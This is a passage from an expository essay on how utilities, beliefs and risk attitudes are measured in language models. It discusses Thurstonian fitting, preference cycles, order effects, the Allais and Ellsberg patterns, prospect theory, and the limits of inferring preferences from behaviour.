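Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the mug has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The means differ by 0.8, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The model should therefore choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible, and the means serve as the utilities. As with Savage's utilities, the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

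*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version in which every outcome has a standard deviation of 1. This version has half as many parameters to estimate, but it cannot represent a model whose utilities vary more for some outcomes than for others.

The distances between the fitted utilities come from how consistently the model chooses. If it always chose the better of two outcomes, its answers would rank the outcomes but would not show how far apart they are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that as the temperature approaches zero, the choices preserve only the ranking. The fitted distances therefore depend on what the experimenter assumes about the noise in the model's choices.

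Independent noise is a strong assumption. A language model might always choose a kayak with a paddle over the same kayak without one, yet choose inconsistently between either kayak and various sums of money. The inconsistency suggests that the utility of each kayak is noisy. But if the two kayaks had independent noise, the language model would sometimes choose the one without the paddle, so a utility model that assumes independent noise can't fit both patterns.

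### Transitivity and fit

Preferences are *transitive* if an agent that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. If it prefers *z* to *x* instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function can represent them. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that cycles became much rarer as models became more capable, falling below 1 per cent for the largest models.

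They also held back some of the pairs, fitted the utilities to the rest and checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the model's more frequent choice. Across models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that they used as the measure of scale. For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on a program that answered A or B at random:

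| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-back choices predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the chance of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

The random program's first figure is above 50 per cent because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. If the logarithms are base 10, the last row corresponds to a cycle in about 33 per cent of cases for the random program and 2.5 per cent for GPT-4o.

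GPT-4o was clearly not answering at random, but that is a weak standard. Most people would rank a cure for cancer, a coffee mug and an asteroid strike in the same order, and a system that ranked descriptions by how pleasant they sound would also produce few cycles and a good fit. The result supports the claim that large models apply a fairly stable ranking to these descriptions, but it doesn't show what the ranking is based on.

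GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each gave similar utilities across seven languages, and when the questions had typing errors, used different labels for the options or came after long passages of unrelated computer code.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* also reports coherent preferences in all seven recent models tested. The models preferred saving more lives to fewer and elephants to cockroaches. They also repeated some of the disturbing results from 2025, such as valuing atheists and Muslims far above Christians. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The experimenters fitted separate utilities for each model and each subject, using 136 to 168 outcomes per subject and typically about 9,100 questions. They held back 5 per cent of the pairs for testing.

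### Gambles as a check on the scale

Calculating expected utilities requires numerical utilities, not just a ranking. If the fitted utilities are on the right scale, the utility fitted to a gamble should equal the expected utility calculated from its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including gambles such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" among the options. They fitted a separate utility to each gamble from the choices that involved it. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of −0.4, this gamble should have a utility of 0.3. A fitted value of 0.5 would be an error of 0.2.

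More capable models had smaller average errors, with a strong negative correlation (−0.87) between error and MMLU score. However, the correlation does not measure how large the remaining errors are.

The test checks two assumptions at once. One is that the model maximises expected utility, and the other is that the consistency of its choices measures distances in utility correctly. Ramsey measured distances through gambles in the first place, so his scale would pass this test automatically for any agent that maximises expected utility. The same agent could fail on the Thurstonian scale if its noise were not normal and independent. A small error is therefore encouraging on both counts, but a large one would not show which assumption had failed. (An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility needs a different analysis altogether.)

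Noise also makes it harder to measure attitudes to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* cites a result by Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) that some random utility models cannot identify risk aversion. Suppose an agent has the utility function *u*(*x*) = (1 − e^(−*ax*))/*a*, where a larger *a* means more aversion to risk, and must choose between 1 for certain and a coin flip between 0 and 3. The certain payment has an advantage of 0.157 in expected utility both at *a* = 1 and at *a* = 2.8, because a very high *a* shrinks all differences in utility. With softmax noise of size 0.1, agents with either value of *a* take the certain payment in about 83 per cent of runs.

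An experimenter cannot tell the two agents apart with a single gamble, but a second gamble can distinguish them if the noise stays the same. When every payoff is halved, the less risk-averse agent takes the certain payment in about 51 per cent of runs and the more risk-averse one in about 72 per cent.

### How beliefs get back in

One of the 500 outcomes is that the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2 per cent to fight inflation. The prompt presents the increase as a fact but leaves open whether inflation falls or the economy goes into recession. Few people care about interest rates except for effects like these.

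Suppose one model puts the chance of success at 0.75, and gives success a utility of 6 and a recession a utility of −10. It values the announcement at 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2. Another model puts the chance of success at 0.5 and gives success the same utility, but gives a recession a utility of only −2. It values the announcement at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. Both models would give the same answers in every comparison involving the announcement, just as two models in the kidney test can order the same tests for different reasons.

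The fitted utilities seem to include forecasts of this sort. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up either promoted or burnt out. They assigned each start a probability of leading to each ending and checked whether a model valued the starts according to their likely endings. More capable models came closer to doing so. When the researchers swapped in unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the utilities fitted worse, which suggests that the models valued hard work partly because of what they expected it to bring.

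Beliefs also matter when the description leaves nothing uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model which already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to observing that it has been. In Jeffrey's terms, an outcome the model already expects has little news value. Suppose a model values a cure at 10 and a kayak at 2, and does not otherwise expect a kayak. Learning of the cure gives it an expected utility of 10. Learning of the kayak gives it 2 plus 10 times the probability it already assigned to a cure. If that probability is 0.01, the kayak option is worth 2.1 and the model chooses the cure. If the probability is 0.9, the kayak option is worth 11 and the model chooses the kayak, although it values the cure five times as much.

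The researchers report little distortion from this in practice, but they suggest giving all models a common baseline, since each one otherwise supplies its own. For instance, a prompt could state that no cure currently exists and that everything except the chosen outcome will stay the same.

Hidden assumptions also make the most widely quoted numbers in *Utility Engineering*, its "exchange rates", hard to interpret. The paper fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of *N* units of each good, then solved for the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. These results may reflect judgements of what people are worth, assumptions about the people concerned, or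 both. Life expectancy can't explain the ranking, because it is lower in Pakistan than in the other two countries. A belief that Americans would probably have been rescued anyway might explain part of it.

Some of the gambles in *Utility Engineering* leave out the probabilities, so their utilities should depend on the model's own beliefs. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of individual Democrats winning, weighted by how likely the model thinks each is to win. This is Jeffrey's rule for the desirability of "*A* or *B*". For these gambles, the correlation between error and MMLU score was −0.68, weaker than when the prompt gave the probabilities.

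Suppose only two Democrats could win, and a model assigns a utility of 2 to the first one winning, 0 to the second one winning, and 1.2 to a Democratic victory. If the model maximises expected utility, its utility for a Democratic victory is the probability-weighted average of the two candidates' utilities, so it must give the first candidate a probability of 0.6, given that a Democrat wins. If it states a probability of 0.4 instead, the average would be 0.8, so either the model isn't averaging or 0.4 isn't its belief. An experimenter can assume that the model averages and infer its belief, or use a known belief to test whether it averages, but can't do both with the same answers.

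### Equal steps in utility without a known probability

Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe's *trade-off method* measures utility using gambles on an event, without needing to know the event's probability. They published it in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996).

Take any uncertain event, such as rain in Lisbon next Tuesday, and write *p* for the agent's belief in it. The experimenter fixes two modest payoffs for a dry day, a larger one *R* and a smaller one *r*, and a starting payoff *x*₀ for a wet day. The agent then compares two gambles:

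- *x*₀ if it rains and *R* if it stays dry
- *x*₁ if it rains and *r* if it stays dry

The experimenter raises *x*₁ until the agent is indifferent. At that point the extra payoff on a wet day exactly makes up for the smaller payoff on a dry one:

*p* × *u*(*x*₁) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*r*) = *p* × *u*(*x*₀) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*R*),

which rearranges to

*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₀) = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*u*(*R*) − *u*(*r*)].

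Next, the experimenter replaces *x*₀ with *x*₁ and looks for a payoff *x*₂ that makes the agent indifferent again. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so *u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁) equals *u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₀). The experimenter doesn't know the size of these steps, because it depends on *p*, but repeating the procedure gives a series of payoffs equally spaced in utility.

For example, let *R* be 16, *r* be 9 and *x*₀ be 100, and let the agent have square-root utility and a belief in rain of one third. The right-hand side is 2 × (4 − 3) = 2, so each payoff must have a square root 2 higher than the last. The agent's answers are 144, 196, 256 and 324. If we set the utility of 100 to 0 and the utility of 324 to 1, the payoffs between them have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The gaps between payoffs grow from 44 to 68 while the steps in utility stay equal, so extra money is worth less and less to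 this agent.

An agent with the same utility function but a belief of one half would take smaller steps, to 121, 144, 169 and 196. In both series, 144 is halfway in utility between 100 and 196. The belief changes the size of the steps but not the shape of the utility function. The belief still cancels if the agent distorts it, as long as rain gets the same weight in every choice.

Once we know the utilities, we can work out the agent's belief from an ordinary gamble. Suppose the first agent is indifferent between 160 for certain and a gamble that pays 324 if it rains and 100 if it doesn't. 160 is about a third of the way from 144 to 196, so its utility is about 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33. By Ramsey's formula, that is also the agent's belief in rain. Unlike Ramsey's method, the trade-off method doesn't have to begin with an event that the agent considers exactly as likely as not.

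The first part of the method works even for an agent that values money differently in wet and dry weather, because every step is a difference in the utility of money on a wet day, so the steps remain equal. The second part fails for such an agent because it compares money across the two kinds of weather. For example, the husband whose wife is having an operation could give a valid series of payoffs, but his gambles would still give a wrong measure of his belief that she will survive.

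Each answer becomes part of the next question, so mistakes carry forward. If the agent answered 150 instead of 144, the later steps would start from the wrong value and the first step would be longer than the rest.

An experimenter could use the method on a language model by offering points and finding indifference from repeated choices, as with matching probabilities. If the payoffs in the series were equally spaced, the model's utility would be linear in points, as bets and scoring rules assume. If each payoff were a constant multiple of the one before, that would support the logarithmic curve behind the exchange rates. The method only works for things that come in adjustable amounts, such as money or lives saved, so it can't measure the utility of a kayak. The method would also fail if the model changed its estimate of rain whenever the payoffs changed.

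### Forced answers and indifference

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it preferred $3,000 or a car, it answered "A", and it answered "A" again when they swapped the options. A choice that changes with the order of the options shows an *order effect*. A critic might conclude that the model was just picking a letter and had no preferences to measure.

The researchers reply that when the prompt doesn't let a model say it is indifferent, the model expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. In both orders, GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Order effects were rarer in more capable models, and those that remained usually favoured one letter, A for GPT-4o and B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split between the two options. Across many models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much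 better with this averaging.

The example shows that GPT-4o has preferences about cars and money, but the evidence that order effects mean indifference is weaker. Averaging over the two orders would improve the fit just as much if the model had a bias towards one letter that overpowered its weaker preferences. Suppose a model would choose *x* over *y* in 73 per cent of runs without a bias, and that a bias towards A adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing whichever option comes first. It would choose *x* in 98 per cent of runs when *x* came first and in 12 per cent when *x* came second. The average is 55 per cent, so a clear preference would look like near-indifference.

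Slightly improving one option would help to separate the explanations. An agent that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,100 to the car. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" from $2,000 to $6,000, it would be unlikely to be indifferent at every amount, since it presumably prefers more money to less. It would either have a bias that hid its weak preferences or have no settled way of comparing cars with money.

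Refusals are a related problem. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counted an answer as half a vote for each option if the software could not read it as A or B. If a model declined to compare the lives of Christians and Muslims in half of the runs and chose the same group in the other half, it would be recorded as choosing that group 75 per cent of the time. Declining to rank two groups is different from valuing them equally, and a model may decline because its developer trained it to.

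### Making an outcome better and worse

A utility function that fits one set of answers may not predict new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* gradually better or worse. If a model prefers *A* to *B*, it should also prefer an improved version of *A* to *B*.

They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven versions of an outcome, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below and three better above. The versions differ in quality, not quantity, so a ladder might run from a poor generator to an excellent one but not from one generator to five. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the versions in several ways, and 100 of 146 ladders passed.

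Each model compared every version on a ladder with the same 30 outside statements, ten times in each order at temperature 0. For one ladder and one statement, this gives seven win rates, the shares of answers in which the model chose the ladder's version. The win rates should never fall from one version to the next better one. Each model produced 3,000 such series, and the main score is the percentage without a single dip. The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. Six models took the test both with and without writing out reasoning first:

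| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. So a model could prefer the fifth version to the fourth and the fourth to some outside statement, and then prefer the outside statement to the fifth.

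Random variation in the model's utilities doesn't explain this. In any random utility model, whenever the fourth version beats the statement, either the fifth version also beats the statement or the fourth beats the fifth. So the fourth version's win rate against the statement can exceed the fifth's by at most the chance that the fourth beats the fifth. If that chance is around 3 per cent, a true dip of 10 percentage points is impossible, however the noise is distributed. Adjacent versions are probably harder to tell apart than the average pair, which would allow somewhat larger dips. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not distinguish between some of them.

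The score is also strict, because one small dip among six steps fails the whole series. If the steps failed independently, an average of 59.5 per cent would correspond to a dip at about 8 per cent of steps. Because of this strictness, the researchers included more lenient measures too. The closest series without dips accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in win rates on average, and knowing a version's place on its ladder helped to predict held-out choices. They conclude that the models respond to improvements but do not have fully ordered preferences, which seems fair.

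The score is too lenient on flat series. A series that never changes has no dips, so a program that always answered "A" would score 100 per cent. A coherent model should produce some flat series, because some statements are better or worse than everything on a ladder. But Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the highest score, also had the smallest share of series with a statistically significant upward trend, 58 per cent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered their share of significant trends, so some of the improvement may come from flatter series. In GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered the score.

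Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that coherence grows with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60 per cent. The researchers caution that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. Still, the results show that a more capable model is not necessarily more coherent on this test.

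Their explanation of where the dips occur is less well supported. Scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom and highest for "life and species". They suggest this is because models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. But only one of the 100 ladders concerns religion and three concern personal freedom, so a few awkwardly written versions could produce the same pattern.

The frequent dips are compatible with the very rare cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, so a model can rank them correctly even if its judgements are rough. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are close in value, so small inconsistencies can reverse their win rates. The fitted utilities are therefore more reliable for showing that GPT-4o prefers a cure for cancer to a kayak than for estimating how many American lives it would exchange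 for one Japanese life. Estimating an exchange rate requires finding the quantity at which the model's choice changes, and its answers are least consistent near that quantity.

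## What happens when a model does not maximise expected utility

Most of the calculations so far assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent choosing among lotteries with known chances does this, for some utility function, if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: its preferences never form a cycle.
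- *Continuity*: if it prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, some mixture of *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M*.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference.

*Sparks of Rationality* tested all four on several families of language models. Models complied more often when they reasoned in writing before answering.

The consequences depend on which axiom is violated. An agent with intransitive preferences has no utility function to recover. If only independence fails, the agent may still have stable beliefs and utilities, but measuring them with ordinary gambles will give wrong values.

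### Choices that form a cycle

Suppose a model books the better-rated of two hotels unless it costs at least £10 more, in which case it books the cheaper one. Hotel X costs £100 and is rated 7, Y costs £108 and is rated 8, and Z costs £116 and is rated 9. The model prefers Y to X and Z to Y, but X to Z.

A Thurstonian model fitted to these choices would still produce utilities. Each hotel wins one comparison and loses one, so all three utilities would be equal, and the model would predict a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. The agent would look indifferent even though it always makes the same choice from a given pair.

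*Sparks of Rationality* looked for preference cycles among sets of three options, such as a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death and a silence that leads to a death. To test completeness, it asked each question with the options in both orders and counted a changed answer as a violation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* defines completeness as putting all probability on the tokens for the listed options. A model that always answered "A" would fail the first completeness test and pass the second, so a completeness score is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

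### Choosing from a budget

Economists have a test for cycles in choices among many baskets of goods. Suppose a shopper has £12 a week. In the first week apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 loaves. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 loaves. Each basket would have cost £9 in the other week, so each week the shopper turned down a basket that was £3 cheaper than the one they bought.

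A basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought it when the other was affordable, or if a chain of such choices leads from the first basket to the second. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* requires that if one basket is revealed preferred to a second, the shopper never buys the second when the first costs strictly less than the budget. The shopper above violates this axiom. By Afriat's theorem (1967), a finite set of budget choices satisfies the axiom if and only if a single utility function that increases with the amount of each good explains them all.

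Afriat also proposed an index of how serious the violations are. We multiply every budget by a factor *e* between 0 and 1 before checking which other baskets were affordable. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each comparison holds only if £9 is at most *e* × £12, so the index is 0.75. An index of 1 normally means there is no violation.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 such problems about risk, time, sharing with others and food. The average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. Andrews points out that these problems involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that richer problems might be harder to pass. He also reports less favourable later results. Wen (2025) found that giving a model a specialist role, such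 as biotechnology expert or economist, substantially reduced compliance, and Seror (2024) found that models differed when the choices were moral.

Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate the axiom, if a rejected basket cost exactly the whole budget. He proves that this almost never happens when the experimenter draws prices at random and the model spends its whole budget. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistencies. These are positive exactly when the axiom fails, but a tiny change in one basket can make them jump.

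A high score doesn't determine the utility function, since many functions usually fit the same purchases. It also doesn't show that an agent maximises *expected* utility. In a budget problem about risk, the "goods" are payoffs in different states of the world, and an agent that distorts every probability can still score highly as long as it ranks the baskets of payoffs consistently.

### The Allais pattern

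The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In one version of his problem, a person makes two choices:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

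Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If nothing has a utility of 0, $5 million has a utility of 1, and $1 million has a utility of *u*, then the first choice implies that *u* > 0.10 + 0.89*u*, so *u* is above 0.909. The second implies that 0.11*u* < 0.10, so *u* is below 0.909. An experimenter who used only one of the choices would not notice the inconsistency and would report a bound on *u* that the other choice contradicts.

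*Sparks of Rationality* tested independence on language models with similar pairs of choices. In one pair, the model chose first between $30 and $20, and then between a 67 per cent chance of $30 and a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise. But the prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain, which assigns it a linear utility function. The model's score therefore measures how well it applies that function, and can't show whether it would produce the Allais pattern if it followed its own preferences.

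Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave no such instruction in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which put gambles resembling the classic problems to 20 language models and 360 people. The people's choices correlated at only 0.14 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff, which the researchers attribute to having picked gambles on which people deviate most. The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. An agent that maximises expected payoff satisfies independence, so a reasoning model is unlikely to show a strong Allais pattern.

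### What a bet reveals under probability weighting

One explanation of the Allais pattern is that people treat an increase in probability from 99 to 100 per cent as more important than an increase from 10 to 11 per cent. *Probability weighting* represents this by replacing each probability *p* with a weight *w*(*p*). A common formula is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 means no distortion and a γ somewhat below 1 gives too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. With γ = 0.7, the last percentage point before certainty adds about 0.052 to the weight, while the step from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.010. In the version of the theory that most economists now use, an agent with these weights shows the Allais pattern whenever *u* is between about 0.76 and 0.94.

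A bet then reveals *w*(*p*) instead of *p*. This is what the agent would ask for a free ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, assuming that its utility is linear in money:

| Belief | Price of the ticket with γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 |

As with the risk-averse agent, the prices for an event and its complement add up to less than 1 although the beliefs are coherent.

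Probability weighting is easy to mistake for risk aversion. The agent with square-root utility priced a ticket at *p*², or 0.49 for a belief of 0.7. An agent with linear utility and the weighting function *w*(*p*) = *p*² would price every such ticket the same way, whatever the prize. We can tell the two agents apart by offering a gamble with two positive prizes. The square-root agent would value a coin flip between £100 and £400 at £225, while the agent that squares probabilities would value it at £175.

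In the kidney test, each answer risks one kind of loss. An agent with the weighting formula above orders the test when *w*(*p*) × *M* > *w*(1 − *p*) × *F*. The two weights have the same denominator, so after taking logarithms the condition is that

γ × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + log *r*

is positive. Choices now depend on three unknowns instead of two. If γ is 0.7 and the agent treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, it starts ordering tests at a stated risk of 12 per cent instead of 20. An experimenter who ignored the weighting would infer a cost ratio of 7.2.

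Ramsey's method also mismeasures utility. An even chance gets a weight of only 0.46, so an agent with linear utility is indifferent between £46 and a coin flip for £100 or nothing. The method would therefore place £46 halfway in utility between nothing and £100, and the agent would wrongly appear to have diminishing marginal utility for money.

The trade-off method avoids this error because the weights cancel. (The rainy-day payoff has to stay the larger one throughout, since in some versions of the theory an event's weight depends on whether it brings the better or the worse outcome.) But if the experimenter then infers the agent's belief in rain from an ordinary gamble, the result is again *w*(*p*).

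The weights cancel in matching probabilities too, so these do recover *p*, provided the weight rises whenever the probability rises. This may not hold for language models. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked GPT-4-Turbo to predict which gambles people would choose, without letting it reason first. A mixture of two weighting functions, one linear and one almost flat, fitted its predictions best, as if the model sometimes ignored the probabilities. These were predictions about people, so the model's own choices may differ. But if an agent's weighting function is flat, every known chance matches every event, so matching probabilities can't reveal its beliefs.

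### Fitting prospect theory to models

*Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, combines probability weighting with a value function for gains and losses. In the usual formulas, a gain of *x* is worth *x*^σ and a loss of *x* is worth −λ × *x*^σ. A λ above 1 means that losses have more weight than equal gains, which is called *loss aversion*. Loss aversion also affects measured beliefs. If λ is 2 and there is no other distortion, the agent accepts an even-money bet only when it believes its chance of winning is above two thirds.

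The newest evidence suggests that recent models depart only slightly from maximising expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took a gamble in 94.3 to 99.9 per cent of the trials in which it had the higher expected value, and in 0.2 to 10 per cent of those in which it had the lower. Some version of prospect theory still gave the best fit for eight of the nine models tested, which is possible because prospect theory includes expected-value maximisation as a special case and can fit small departures from it. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 and showed no consistent loss aversion.

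*Sparks of Rationality* found much the same in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Its weighting function was close to a straight line, its utility was nearly linear in money, and it showed little loss aversion. But when the prompt told it to act afraid, the model turned down every coin flip that could lose money. The largest gain on offer was 2.8 times the smallest loss, so any loss-aversion coefficient λ above 2.8 would explain the refusals equally well.

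Other studies disagree about how well prospect theory describes language models. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that it emerges in models, depending on how the prompt describes the scenario, and suggests that models acquired the bias along with human language. Wang and colleagues ran 35 lottery choices 256 times each on seven models and found that the theory did not fit two of them by their standards. For the other five, λ ranged from 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B to 4 for GPT-5 Mini, compared with 2.63 in their benchmark human study. But they told the two reasoning models not to calculate expected values, which those models might otherwise have done. Their formula also had no separate parameter for noise, so σ reflected both the model's attitude to risk and the consistency of its choices.

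A good fit doesn't guarantee meaningful parameters. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human choices, and both fitted about equally well. But γ was 0.13 in one version, which means an extreme distortion of probabilities, and 0.79 in the other, which is similar to the γ of most language models.

They trace the discrepancy to choices in which every outcome is a loss. In these choices, the loss-aversion parameter λ and the parameter for how decisively the agent chooses both multiply the difference in value between the options, so only their product affects the answers. An agent with strong loss aversion that chooses erratically would make the same choices as one with weak loss aversion that chooses decisively. The fitting procedure can also compensate for a poor estimate of either parameter by distorting γ.

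Ge and colleagues also replaced stated chances with lists of past payoffs, such as $100 fifteen times and nothing five times. The reasoning models mostly stayed close to expected value, while the conversational models changed considerably. GPT-4.1's estimated γ, for example, fell from 2.17 to 0.74. But with a list, the model has to judge the chances itself. A model that misjudges how often $100 appears could make the same choices as one that counts correctly and then distorts the resulting probability. A weighting function estimated from such lists therefore reflects both the model's beliefs about the chances and how it weights them.

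### The Ellsberg pattern and ambiguity aversion

Daniel Ellsberg described a different problem in 1961. One urn holds 25 red balls and 25 black ones. Another holds 50 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. If these choices revealed their beliefs, they would have to think that the chance of drawing red from the second urn is below one half, and that the chance of drawing black is too. The two chances must add up to 1, so no belief fits both choices.

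*Ambiguity aversion*, a preference for bets with known chances, explains the pattern. It also lowers matching probabilities. Someone who considers both colours equally likely might have a matching probability of 0.4 for each, for a total of only 0.8. An experimenter who asked only about red would conclude that the person thought black was more likely.

Even if we know an agent's matching probabilities for an event and for its not happening, more than one belief can fit them. Suppose they are 0.22 for a fall in a share price and 0.58 for no fall. The agent's belief in a fall is 0.275 if its matching probabilities are 0.8 times its beliefs, but 0.2 if they are 0.1 plus 0.6 times its beliefs.

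Three events can settle the matter. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (2018), Aurélien Baillon and colleagues divide the possibilities into three events and measure matching probabilities for each one and each pair. Suppose the price can fall, stay flat or rise, and the agent has these attitudes:

| Event | Belief | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.2 | 0.22 |
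| Flat | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| Rise | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Fall or flat | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Fall or rise | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Flat or rise | 0.8 | 0.58 |

The experimenter sees only the last column. Whatever the agent believes, its beliefs in the single events average one third and its beliefs in the pairs average two thirds. The matching probabilities average 0.30 and 0.50, so they rise by 0.20 when belief rises by one third. If matching probability is a linear function of belief, the slope is 0.6 and the intercept is 0.1, and the experimenter can calculate each belief from its matching probability. The method therefore assumes only that the distortion is linear and the same for all the events, which is weaker than assuming that the agent is neutral about ambiguity.

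*Sparks of Rationality* reports strong ambiguity aversion in a choice between two urns like Ellsberg's. One model, the version of Olmo 3 that does not reason first, seemed neutral, but it was mostly following the order in which the options appeared.

The bets in the sample prompt paid out only on red, so a model that expected the unknown urn to hold mostly black balls would also choose the known urn. Offering the same bets on black would rule this out. The frequency of the choice also does not measure the strength of the aversion, because the experimenters had the models give their most probable answer instead of sampling. A model with a matching probability of 0.49 for red would choose the known urn as reliably as one with a matching probability of 0.1, although the error in a measured belief would be negligible at 0.49 and large at 0.1. Repeating the choice with known urns that hold 20,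 15 or 10 red balls would show which figure is closer to the truth.

### When the decision procedure is unknown

Each of these corrections requires the experimenter to assume how the agent departs from expected utility. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what behaviour can reveal without such an assumption. The paper is about inferring what people want, but its argument applies to any agent.

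"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent by a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation and serves as its utility, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation can't work out the reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. For example, a model that picks a kayak over a mug may want the kayak and choose well, want the mug and always choose the worse option, or want nothing and say "kayak" regardless.

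More observation does not help, since the observer already knows all the behaviour. Choosing the wrong reward function could also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the observer does on the agent's behalf, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function, and argue that this favours the wrong answers:

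1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Given the behaviour, a few more lines of code produce some absurd pairs. One has a planner that ignores rewards and a reward function that is always zero. Another has a planner that takes the highest immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. A third reverses the signs of both parts of the second.
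3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. A sensible pair has to specify how far, and in which situations, the agent falls short of its goals. The behaviour alone does not contain this information, so the sensible pair is probably more complex.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible pair of goals and decision procedure from one in which the agent has the opposite goals and acts against them, because reversing both signs takes very little code.

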